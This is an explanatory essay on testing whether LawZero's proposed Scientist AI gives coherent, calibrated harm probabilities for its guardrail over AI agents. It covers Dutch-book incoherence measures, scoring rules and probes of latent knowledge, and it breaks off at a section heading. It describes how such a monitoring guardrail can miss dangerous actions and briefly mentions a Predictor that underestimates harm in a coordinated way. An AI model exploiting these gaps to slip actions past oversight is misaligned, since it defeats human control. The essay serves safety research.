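# Testing whether an AI's probability estimates are coherent, calibrated and close to the Bayesian ideal

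## What the Scientist AI promises and what a test would have to measure

The Scientist AI is a proposed type of AI that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and pursues no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived it, and it is being developed by LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero wants to use it first as a check on other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a program around it blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The safety of this arrangement depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the Scientist AI estimates a 2% risk for an action whose real risk is 40%, the action goes through, whatever the reason for the error.

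LawZero's mathematical argument that the estimates will be accurate holds in the limit of unlimited computing power. A real system has limited computing power, so its estimates will have some error, and the argument does not establish how large that error is. Tests of probability estimates are much older than AI. For example, one can check whether a forecaster's probabilities for rain and for no rain add up to one, or count how often it rained after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Whether such tests would expose an error that matters to a safety check depends on what the Scientist AI has to compute.

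### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. A program first rewrites the raw training sources so that every record is marked as either a direct observation or a "communication act". Direct observations include measurements, the outputs of computations and proved statements. Most records are communication acts, which record that a named source asserted something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upward enters the data as a true record of what the society wrote in 2025, and the system has to assign a probability to the claim itself. The authors call this rewriting contextualization. It is meant to let the system learn from human text without learning to imitate it, or, as LawZero's *An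 AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) puts it, to separate "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its probability for y given x. Suppose an AI agent is about to run a clean-up script on a company's servers. The statement is "customer records will be lost", and the context describes the script and the servers. The Predictor can estimate the probability in one step, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes relevant intermediate statements that nobody has observed to be true or false, such as "the script points at the live database". The Predictor might then give a probability of 0.25 that the script points there, 0.8 that records will be lost if it does, and 0.04 that they will be lost if it does not. The probability that records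 will be lost is the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23.

Perhaps the network's one-step answer was 0.1. The law of total probability requires that answer to match the one reached through intermediate statements, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to obey the law. Bengio and colleagues describe one-step answers as "potentially incoherent" and introduce the Explainer partly for that reason. Since no computer could sum over every relevant intermediate statement, the system samples a few sets of them and averages the results. The paper uses Q for the final answer by either route, so the quality of Q depends on the sampling at run time as well as on the trained network.

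Ordinary code called the scaffold surrounds the Predictor and contains the guardrail. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm specified by the designers if the system releases an answer or allows an action. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer or blocks the action. The formal version measures the difference in the log-odds of harm between releasing and withholding. With a plain threshold of 0.2, the guardrail would block the clean-up script if it used the averaged estimate of 0.23, but would let the script run if it used the one-step estimate of 0.1. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to put this guardrail in front of commercial systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

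### What the Predictor tries to approximate

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. A prior is a probability before some piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose 10 of 100 clean-up scripts point at the live database, so the prior for any one of them is 0.1. A log file mentions the live server for 9 of those 10 scripts and for 27 of the other 90. Of the 36 scripts with such a log file, 9 point at the live database, so the posterior for a script with that evidence is 9/36, or 0.25. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation, in which the prior and the evidence together determine the posterior.

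The Scientist AI applies the same rule on an enormous scale. Its prior covers causal models of the world, which are programs specifying how each fact depends on others, and it favours short programs over long ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the resulting ideal as the predictor that "fits the data and has a small description length". Three distributions need separate names:

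- P_n, the target posterior, contains the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would hold given the chosen prior and the n training records.
- Q contains the probabilities that the Predictor actually returns.
- P*, the true distribution, governs the world itself, including which records end up in the training data. Nobody knows it.

The distance from Q to P_n is the approximation gap, which more computing power and better training should shrink. The distance from P_n to P* depends on the data and the prior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates P_n without regard to the effects of its answers. They accept that P_n can be wrong if the prior is bad, the data are thin or the true causal model is missing from the set under consideration. For example, if the training records contain no trace of a new hazard, P_n may give a low probability to a harm that is in fact likely,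 and a flawless Predictor would reproduce the mistake. Bengio and colleagues treat the adequacy of P_n as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

Even the first gap is hard to close, because P_n takes no computation to consult and already includes every logical deduction. If the effect of a script follows logically from its code and the known state of the server, then P_n is already 0 or 1. A Predictor has to work out the effect, and if it runs short of computing power it may reasonably return 0.3. The same applies to a mathematical conjecture that follows from known axioms but has no known proof. Bengio and colleagues do not assume that the Predictor can recognise what is deducible. They also concede that in practice Q will never exactly represent one consistent probability distribution, so some incoherence is certain, though the amount is unknown.

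### What the accuracy argument proves

The training objective reaches its minimum at P_n and nowhere else. This fixes where a perfect optimiser would end up, but says nothing about how close a particular training run comes on a particular question. To get from the one to the other, Bengio and colleagues introduce Assumption 4.13. Let λ_n be the deployment-query distribution, meaning the distribution of questions that the Predictor meets in use, and let Q_t be the Predictor after t steps of training. The assumption is that there is a sequence of error sizes δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

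λ_n{ queries where |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t } → 0 as t → ∞.

The paper explicitly assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the target posterior on nearly all the questions it will meet. This is most of what one would have hoped to see proved, and the later results on accuracy depend on it. The assumption includes no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to calculate the size of the error for a given amount of computing.

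The authors do prove a property they call epistemic caution, which is defined for a level ρ between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a query if its estimate Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while the target P_n is below 1 − ρ, or if Q is below ρ/2 while P_n is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, it fails if it returns more than 0.95 when the target is under 0.9, or less than 0.05 when the target is over 0.1. A family of Predictors is epistemically cautious at level ρ if the share of deployment queries with such failures goes to zero as training continues. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is the problem of eliciting what a model knows internally) has a web page that gives the plain-language version, which is that one can trust the system when it expresses high confidence, though it may withhold knowledge.

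Proposition 4.14 establishes this. On any failing query, Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2. By Assumption 4.13, δ_t eventually drops below ρ/2, and from then on every failing query belongs to a set whose share of queries shrinks to zero. The proof is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the assumption. If the Predictor converges to the target on deployment queries, it will rarely be confident where the target is not. The paper also defines a version for a finite amount of training, in which at most a fraction ε of queries fail, but it doesn't derive a value of ε for any real system.

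Caution is also a weaker property than accuracy. A predictor that returned 0.5 for every statement would be epistemically cautious at every level, because it would never be confident. The guarantee is about shares of queries, so the predictor can still fail on individual ones. Bengio and colleagues note that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, and compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested before. This is not very reassuring for a guardrail, because an unusual action by a capable AI agent is a fairly good example of such conditions.

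Claim 4.18 is the part of the argument that a guardrail would use, because it turns an error bound into a margin. Suppose Q is within δ of P_n on all but a small fraction β of queries. Outside that fraction, whenever Q is inside an interval and more than δ from both ends, P_n is inside it too. For example, if the guardrail should allow an action only when P_n is below 0.2, and δ is 0.05, it should allow only actions for which Q is below 0.15.

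The bound allows exceptions on a fraction β of all queries. If β is one in a thousand, there can be 1,000 exceptions in a million queries. If 500 of those million queries concern seriously dangerous actions, Q could be badly wrong about all 500 and still satisfy the bound. A useful bound would therefore have to hold on the dangerous queries in particular, or have a β much smaller than their share of all queries.

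The larger difficulty is that nobody has a value for δ. Bengio and colleagues write that computing power controls it, and they recommend conservative margins, with abstention where uncertainty is large. But their paper does not cover finite-compute corrections, and they leave quantifying "computational uncertainty" (the error that comes from not having computed enough) to future work. They also suggest that engineers develop an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error, which could be used to raise or lower the guardrail's threshold. Without some such number, developers cannot leave a margin of δ.

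The authors sketch a way to use the Predictor to check its own estimates. The prior and the data determine whether a mathematical statement such as "P_n for this query is below 0.2" is true. The Predictor can therefore assign a probability to the statement, and an intermediate probability would signal that it has not managed the computation. This could well be useful, but the second answer comes from the same network under the same limits. A Predictor that is confidently wrong about a harm may also be confidently wrong about P_n, and measuring how often this happens requires evidence from outside the Predictor.

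The better-known half of the paper also leaves this gap open. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The theorem explicitly excludes mistakes that come only from too little data or computation. The only assurance against those mistakes is the accuracy argument and whatever tests can add to it.

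### Coherence, calibration and closeness to the target

Probability estimates can be good in at least three ways: they can be coherent, calibrated or close to the Bayesian ideal. An AI's estimates can have one of these qualities and lack another, so a test of one doesn't necessarily measure the others.

A predictor is coherent if a single probability distribution fits all of its answers. A tester can check this from the answers alone. The probabilities of harm and of no harm should add up to one, and the one-step route should give the same probability as the route through intermediate statements. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, so testing calibration requires knowing the outcomes. A predictor is close to P_n if its approximation gap is small on each query. Measuring that gap directly would require knowing P_n, and exact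 Bayesian inference over causal models of the whole world is intractable.

The margin in Claim 4.18 depends on how close a predictor's estimates are to the Bayesian ideal, P_n. Coherence and calibration are much easier to test, but a predictor can have both without being close to P_n. Suppose P_n gives 200 of 1,000 proposed actions a harm probability of 0.5 and the other 800 a harm probability of 0, and that it is right about the world, so about 100 of the actions would do harm. A second predictor that returns 0.1 for every action is also coherent and calibrated, but a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.2 would let all 1,000 actions through. With P_n's estimates, the same guardrail would block the 200 risky actions.

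| Group of actions | P_n | Second predictor | Expected harmful actions | Guardrail using P_n | Guardrail using second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 risky | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | blocks all | allows all |
| 800 harmless | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | allows all | allows all |

The second predictor is coherent because its answers fit a probability distribution in which each action has a 10% chance of doing harm, regardless of the features that separate the risky actions from the harmless ones. It returns 0.1 even when the query includes those features, as that distribution requires. It is also calibrated, since about 100 of the 1,000 actions to which it gave a probability of 0.1 were harmful. Yet the guardrail that relies on it lets through every harmful action, while a guardrail with access to P_n stops them all, though it also stops about 100 actions from the risky group that would have done no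 harm.

Epistemic caution can also miss the fault. At ρ = 0.1, a failure on the low side requires an answer below 0.05, and this predictor never goes below 0.1, so it passes. It fails only when ρ is between 0.2 and 0.5. At ρ = 0.4, for instance, all 200 risky actions are failures because the answer of 0.1 is below ρ/2 and the target of 0.5 is above ρ. A guarantee of caution therefore has to hold at a level that matches the guardrail's threshold. In this example that level is ρ = 0.4, but Proposition 4.14 is stated for ρ much smaller than 1.

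A margin would help if it were the right size. On the risky actions, the second predictor's estimates differ from P_n by 0.4. An operator who guessed δ = 0.05 would lower the threshold to 0.15 and still allow everything. An operator who knew that the difference could reach 0.4 would block all 1,000 actions, because no estimate from this predictor could establish a harm probability below 0.2. Blocking everything would make the guardrail useless, but it is the correct response to a predictor that cannot distinguish the two groups.

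Other combinations of the three properties are also possible. A predictor that returned 0.01 for each of the 1,000 actions would be as coherent as the one in the table, but wrong about the overall rate of harm by a factor of ten. A predictor can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of action, one harmful in 40% of cases and the other in 60%. For the probability that an action is harmful, the predictor returns 0.5 for both kinds. For the probability that it is harmless, the predictor returns the correct 0.6 for the first kind and 0.4 for the second. Each of these numbers matches the frequency of the events that received it, but the two probabilities for any one action add up to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1.

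A predictor that matches P_n exactly is coherent, because P_n is a single distribution, but it may still be miscalibrated against the world if P_n is wrong. Outcomes alone can therefore mislead a tester in two ways. A predictor that matches P_n exactly can look bad because the data were poor, and one that doesn't match it, like the one in the table, can look good because its errors cancel. Sorting the 1,000 actions by the right feature would reveal those errors, since half of one group would be harmful and none of the other, but the tester would first have to think of that feature.

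### What exists as of December 2026

There is not yet a Scientist AI to run these tests on. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm for it. They say they have not verified empirically that current training procedures can match the expressive power of ordinary language models, and they list empirical validation of epistemic caution as an open direction. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA for "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale". Be Giant reported in November that the first working products are due to be demonstrated in 2027.

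In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the Scientist AI's design and one experiment. In the experiment, researchers disturbed the activations of existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. This is relevant to whether a model can notice that it is in training, but not to how accurate its probability estimates are. The page listed no trained Predictor and no evaluation of one.

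So the evidence comes from substitutes. The obvious ones are ordinary language models, which already answer questions about probability in natural language. They are imperfect substitutes because LawZero does not plan to start the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, and the Predictor's training objective penalises inconsistencies that ordinary training does not. Incoherence in a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a Scientist AI would be incoherent, but it does show what kinds of failure a test can detect. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pre-trained model with the new objective as an informative experiment. The other substitutes are small networks trained on artificial problems, where the posterior is simple enough to compute exactly and the approximation gap can be measured. These networks are far smaller than a model of the whole world would be.

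An experiment on language models shows how far coherence and accuracy can differ. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven commercial models short sets of records, such as the past reports of several news sources, and asked for the probability of a claim both directly and by way of a hidden fact, such as whether one source was careful. The exact probability could be computed for every question, so Potash could measure how much the two routes disagreed separately from how far the answers were from the exact probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent of the seven, the routes differed on average by 0.08 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), while the direct answer missed the exact probability by 0.34. Near 50%, these differences are about 2 and 8 percentage points.

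Agreement between the two routes was not a good reason to trust an answer. Even on questions where the routes agreed to within 0.1, the direct answers were off by an average of between 0.21 and 0.41 across the seven models. Some of that error comes from questions that state rates in words like "usually", which a model can turn into the wrong number and then use consistently. In every model, a larger mismatch between the routes tended to go with a larger error, so incoherence was still a reason to doubt an answer.

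## How coherence is measured and what it implies

Potash measured incoherence as the disagreement between two ways of reaching the same answer, which tests a single rule of probability. A set of answers to fifty related questions can break many rules at once, or pass every simple check and still fit no probability distribution, so a tester needs a measure that covers the whole set. Existing measures treat the stated probabilities as betting prices and compute how much a bettor could win for certain at those prices. They build on a theorem that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s.

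### De Finetti's theorem

A stated probability of 0.6 can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.5 that a clean-up script will lose customer records and 0.6 that it won't. A bettor sells the Predictor both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor pays back 1 and keeps 0.10 whatever the script does. A set of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book. If the probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bettor could have made the same profit by buying both tickets.

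By de Finetti's theorem, no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities of any finite list of events if and only if some probability distribution gives every event its stated probability. The "if" half has a short proof. If such a distribution exists, each ticket's expected value under it equals its price, so every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero and cannot make a profit in every outcome.

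Coherence also has a geometric description. Each possible outcome makes some of the events true and others false, so we can write it as a point with a coordinate of 1 for each true event and 0 for each false one. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these points. These forecasts fill a solid with flat faces. If a forecast lies outside the solid, a flat plane separates it from the solid, and the plane's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book.

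The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how philosophers use the theorem to argue that rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability. Her degrees of belief make certain bets acceptable to her, and if they break the rules, some of those bets add up to a sure loss. Some versions of the argument also assume that she will take the bets. A test of the Predictor needs none of these premises, because nobody has to bet against it and the profit only measures incoherence.

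The tester has to ask for the probability that a statement is true, rather than use the probability that the language model will write it. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove that the second quantity cannot obey the rule for negation, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so those of a sentence and its negation add up to less than one if any other string has a chance of appearing.

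### Arbitrage profit

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposed de Finetti's theorem as a label-free test of AI systems, meaning one that needs no knowledge of how events turned out, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, then applied it to stock forecasts. The tester first lists the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish. For "customer records will be lost" and "payroll records will be lost" there are four: both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 otherwise. Let p_i be the stated probability of event i and b_i the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. The arbitrage profit is

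ℓ(p) = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's total gain if atom j comes about. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the smallest gain across all atoms, and the cap on the total stake keeps that gain finite. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave probabilities for a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. At these prices, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps the difference between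 the 0.8167/3 collected and the 0.7833/3 spent, a sure profit of 0.0111 per unit staked.

The same number has a second meaning, which Andrews and Sarkar derive in three steps:

1. A bettor's worst atom is also the worst case over all probability distributions π on the atoms, because an average is never below its lowest member.
2. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if an opponent chooses π first and the bettor chooses the stakes afterwards.
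3. A bettor who already knows π does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose stated probability differs most from its probability under π.

The opponent therefore picks the π that makes the largest difference as small as possible:

ℓ(p) = min_π max_i |(Mπ)_i − p_i|.

Here (Mπ)_i is the probability of event i under π. The arbitrage profit is thus the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the stock example, the probabilities in the nearest coherent set are 0.0111 higher for each narrow range and 0.0111 lower for the wide one, so the two narrow ranges sum to the wide range's probability of 0.8056.

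This second reading gives a lower bound on the approximation gap. The target posterior P_n is a coherent set of probabilities, so the Predictor's answers can't be closer to P_n than they are to the nearest coherent set. If a Predictor gave the three answers above for a single context, at least one of them would differ from P_n by 0.0111 or more, and the tester would know this without knowing P_n. An arbitrage profit of 0.05 on a set of queries would refute a claim that Q is within 0.02 of P_n on all of them, but in neither case would the tester learn which answer was wrong.

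The bound can be very loose, and it depends on the questions. Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it. If the events have no logical connection, the profit is zero, because any list of probabilities for them fits some distribution. The profit also depends on how many events the Dutch book covers. A mismatch of 0.03 between an event and its negation gives a profit of 0.015, while the same mismatch spread over the three stock ranges gives 0.01. Rounding answers to four decimal places moves each probability by at most 0.00005, so it can't create a profit larger than that.

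### The logarithmic version

A change from 0.50 to 0.51 and a change from 0.001 to 0.011 count the same in the arbitrage profit, although the second multiplies the estimated risk by eleven. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that is sensitive to such ratios. An imaginary bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer that posts a price for each statement and lets traders change it. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to r receives log r − log p if the statement is true, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The measure, V, is the largest reward that the bettor can guarantee by changing the forecaster's prices.

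Suppose the forecaster gives probability a to an event and c to its negation. The bettor moves the prices to r and 1 − r. The total reward is

- 2 log r − log a − log(1 − c) if the event happens,
- 2 log(1 − r) − log(1 − a) − log c if it does not.

The guaranteed reward is highest when the two are equal. Solving for r and substituting gives

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − c)) + √((1 − a)c) ).

If a forecaster gives an event probability a = 0.5 and its negation probability c = 0.6, it has in effect given the event two probabilities, 0.5 directly and 0.4 by way of the negation, and V is about 0.01. If a = 0.01 and c = 0.89, the event's two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.11, and V is about 0.057. V is larger in the second case even though in both cases a + c differs from 1 by 0.1 and the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

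Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, derive that for a small mismatch d around a probability q, the logarithmic measure is roughly d²/(4q(1 − q)). The divisor is 1 at q = 0.5 and about 0.04 at q = 0.01, so the same small mismatch counts about 25 times as much at the lower probability.

This should suit a guardrail, where the important probabilities are often small, but a tester must still choose a threshold. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, the score for giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its absence. Suppose a Predictor gives 0.001 to a harm and 0.99 to its absence. The second answer implies a risk of 0.01, ten times the first, yet V is only 0.0047 and the pair passes. A threshold chosen for questions about elections is probably too lenient for rare disasters.

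Some mismatch may be sampling noise, since the Predictor can average over a few randomly chosen sets of intermediate statements. Paleka and colleagues use another measure to account for such noise. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurred, then count how many standard deviations the actual mismatch is from what that forecaster would produce. Their cutoff corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level, and a pair of probabilities at 0.5 and 0.59 just passes. They chose 400 to set how strict the test is, not to estimate any forecaster's real noise.

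### What a forecaster gains from coherence

Scoring gives a better reason than betting to care about coherence in a Predictor that never bets. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports its real probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. De Finetti argued for coherence from a squared penalty as well as from betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence.

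Predd and colleagues prove the general result that, when penalties from any continuous proper scoring rule are added up over the events, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent forecast can be outscored in this way. In their example, one event is included in another, as "customer records will be lost" is included in "some records will be lost". A forecaster gives 0.95 to the narrower event and 0.55 to the wider one, which is incoherent because the wider event must be at least as likely. The table compares this forecast's Brier penalties with those of two coherent forecasts: the nearest one, which gives 0.75 to both events, and the one Predd and colleagues use for comparison.

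| What happens | Stated (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) | Predd and colleagues' rival (0.60, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Only the wider event | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Neither event | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

For the Brier score, the proof is close to Pythagoras' theorem. The penalty in a given outcome is the squared distance from the forecast to that outcome's corner of the coherent solid. Moving a forecast from outside the solid to the nearest point in it reduces the squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved. In the table, the forecast moves by 0.2 in each coordinate, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general divergence that has the same property. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination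 Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses extensions to rules that do not add up scores event by event.

Repairing an incoherent Predictor by moving its answers to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to improve the total score, but it can make the one answer that a guardrail uses less accurate. Suppose P_n gives a harm a probability of 0.3. The Predictor correctly returns 0.3 for the harm but 0.94 for its absence. The nearest coherent pair under the Brier score is 0.18 for the harm and 0.82 for its absence. The repair reduces the total squared error against P_n from 0.058 to 0.029, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would have blocked the action before the repair and allows it afterwards.

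### Is less incoherence always better?

Since a finite network will not be perfectly coherent, comparing degrees of incoherence matters more in practice than the theorem itself. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) treat each bet as an investment by either the bookmaker who offers incoherent odds or the gambler who exploits them. A sure loss grows with the size of the bets, so they divide it by the amount that party puts up, which gives two rates of incoherence. Their *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999) applies both rates to forecasters who give lower and upper limits instead of single numbers. Andrews and Sarkar similarly divide by the total stake.

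The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tester asks two Predictors for the probabilities of 100 unrelated events and their negations. The first Predictor's probabilities sum to one for every pair except one, which is off by 0.2. The second's are off by 0.18 on all 100 pairs. The first does worse on arbitrage profit, 0.10 against 0.09, because only the largest discrepancy counts. But it does better on the sum of squared distances to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, 0.02 against 1.62. A tester looking for the worst single error would want the arbitrage profit, and one judging general quality would want the sum.

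The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that a thinker who cannot be fully coherent should still be approximately coherent. They measure incoherence as the divergence from the closest coherent set of beliefs. Staffel's reason, as Konek summarises it in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, is that an incoherent thinker can always make some small move towards coherence that is guaranteed to increase accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks the strategy needs a small adjustment.

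Staffel's argument supports particular changes to a given set of probabilities, but it doesn't imply that the less incoherent of two forecasters is the better one. Suppose P_n gives a harm a probability of 0.4. One Predictor returns 0.35 for the harm and 0.75 for its absence, which is incoherent, while another returns 0.02 and 0.98, which is coherent. By P_n's probabilities, the expected Brier penalty is about 0.51 for the incoherent Predictor and 0.77 for the coherent one. If the harm doesn't happen, though, the coherent Predictor gets the better score. Babic, who works on decision theory, objects to De Bona and Staffel's programme that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck.

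Hess and Levine show that moving to the nearest coherent forecast improves a proper score by at least the distance moved, whatever the outcome, if distance is measured with that score's divergence. No other forecast can guarantee a larger improvement, because the nearest coherent forecast has the lowest expected penalty under its own distribution. The degree of incoherence, measured this way, is therefore the largest improvement a forecaster can guarantee without learning anything about the world. It is probably a small part of most forecasters' total error.

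### Forecasters that are coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster would pass any test of coherence, because its answers to any set of questions fit the distribution that puts all its weight on that outcome. Andrews likewise notes that a model that satisfies every axiom of rational choice has a well-defined prior, but that this prior "could be terrible".

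A forecaster can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still give bad estimates if its prior is bad. In the earlier clean-up example, suppose the forecaster starts with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 that the script points at the live database. The log file then raises that probability only to 0.003, and the forecaster estimates a probability of 0.04 that customer records will be lost, where the correct prior gives 0.23. All of its answers, before and after the evidence, are coherent with each other, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would let the script run.

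Researchers have also tried to use coherence to find out what a language model internally represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on pairs of texts in which the same question ends in "Yes" and in "No". If the probe outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two texts, training minimises

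[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. The hope was that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both. If a rule h assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance by whether its number of letters is even, then a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has zero loss. They also prove that, for a version of the objective that they corrected for a bias, one can turn any probe into a probe for an arbitrary feature without changing its loss.

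These proofs show that bad probes exist, but training might still have avoided them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and trained probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the contrast-consistent probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict that opinion.

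Checking more rules would eliminate some of these features. Hess and Levine propose replacing the penalty for negation with their full measure of incoherence over many related events. A random word would soon fail that test, because its presence in the questions about A, B and "A or B" would not follow the rules for "or". Alice's opinions would still pass if they were consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect that distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates will remain a problem for future methods of this kind. The Scientist AI's training data is supposed to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", but a coherence test can't confirm that the separation worked, because a Predictor that had learned to report the views of one consistent author would also get a perfect score.

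### The cost of a complete check

Andrews notes that the linear program takes polynomial time in the number of events and atoms. The difficulty is that n logically independent statements produce 2ⁿ atoms, which is about a million for 20 statements and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Andrews and Sarkar's basic test has 14 events but only four atoms, because all the events are combinations of the same four ranges for one day's return.

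Checking small groups of questions takes less work but can miss incoherence. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, while the data show each gene in 60% of patients. The doctor's belief implies that every patient has at least one gene from each pair. Checked separately, each pair passes, because two probabilities of 0.6 are compatible with certainty that at least one of the genes is present. But the belief requires an average of at least two genes per patient, and the data give 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Only a check on all six probabilities together, three for the genes and three for the pairs, reveals the Dutch book.

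The general problem is to decide whether any distribution fits the probabilities given for a list of logical formulas. Computer scientists call this probabilistic satisfiability, and Finger explains why it is NP-complete. If k probabilities are coherent, some distribution that fits them puts weight on at most k + 1 atoms, so coherence has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, which places the problem in NP. The problem is also at least as hard as any other in NP, because ordinary logical satisfiability is the special case in which every probability is 1. A polynomial-time method for all cases therefore exists only if P = NP, which is an open question. NP-completeness alone does not prove that the worst cases need exponential time.

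Adding more simple rules does not solve this problem. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-size list of linear constraints can guarantee that the probabilities of statements such as "A or B" fit some probability distribution.

Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. Finger describes column generation, which starts with a few atoms and finds the best fit with only those. A logic solver then searches for another atom that would improve the fit, and the process repeats until the fit is perfect or no such atom exists. The tester must still know how the statements are logically related. Testers usually write the questions themselves so that they know these relations, but nobody has a complete list of what follows from the code of an unfamiliar script. Logical induction, which Andrews mentions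 as a related approach, applies a weaker no-arbitrage condition to logical statements.

The forecaster faces the same computational problem as the tester, unless it is dogmatic. A forecaster that is certain of one complete description of the world can answer any logical question coherently by quickly checking whether the statement is true in that description. A forecaster that gives every possible description some weight must work out whether a statement can be true at all to know whether its probability is above zero, which is an NP-complete problem. With limited computing power, perfect coherence is therefore much easier for a forecaster that has ruled out almost every possibility than for one that has ruled out none.

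## Consistency experiments on language models

Large sets of statements cannot feasibly be checked in full, so experimenters test samples. They choose a few rules of probability, write many small groups of questions to which each rule applies, ask the model each question separately, and count how often the answers break the rule. Where outcomes are known, several teams have also compared a model's incoherence with its accuracy.

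### The first checks

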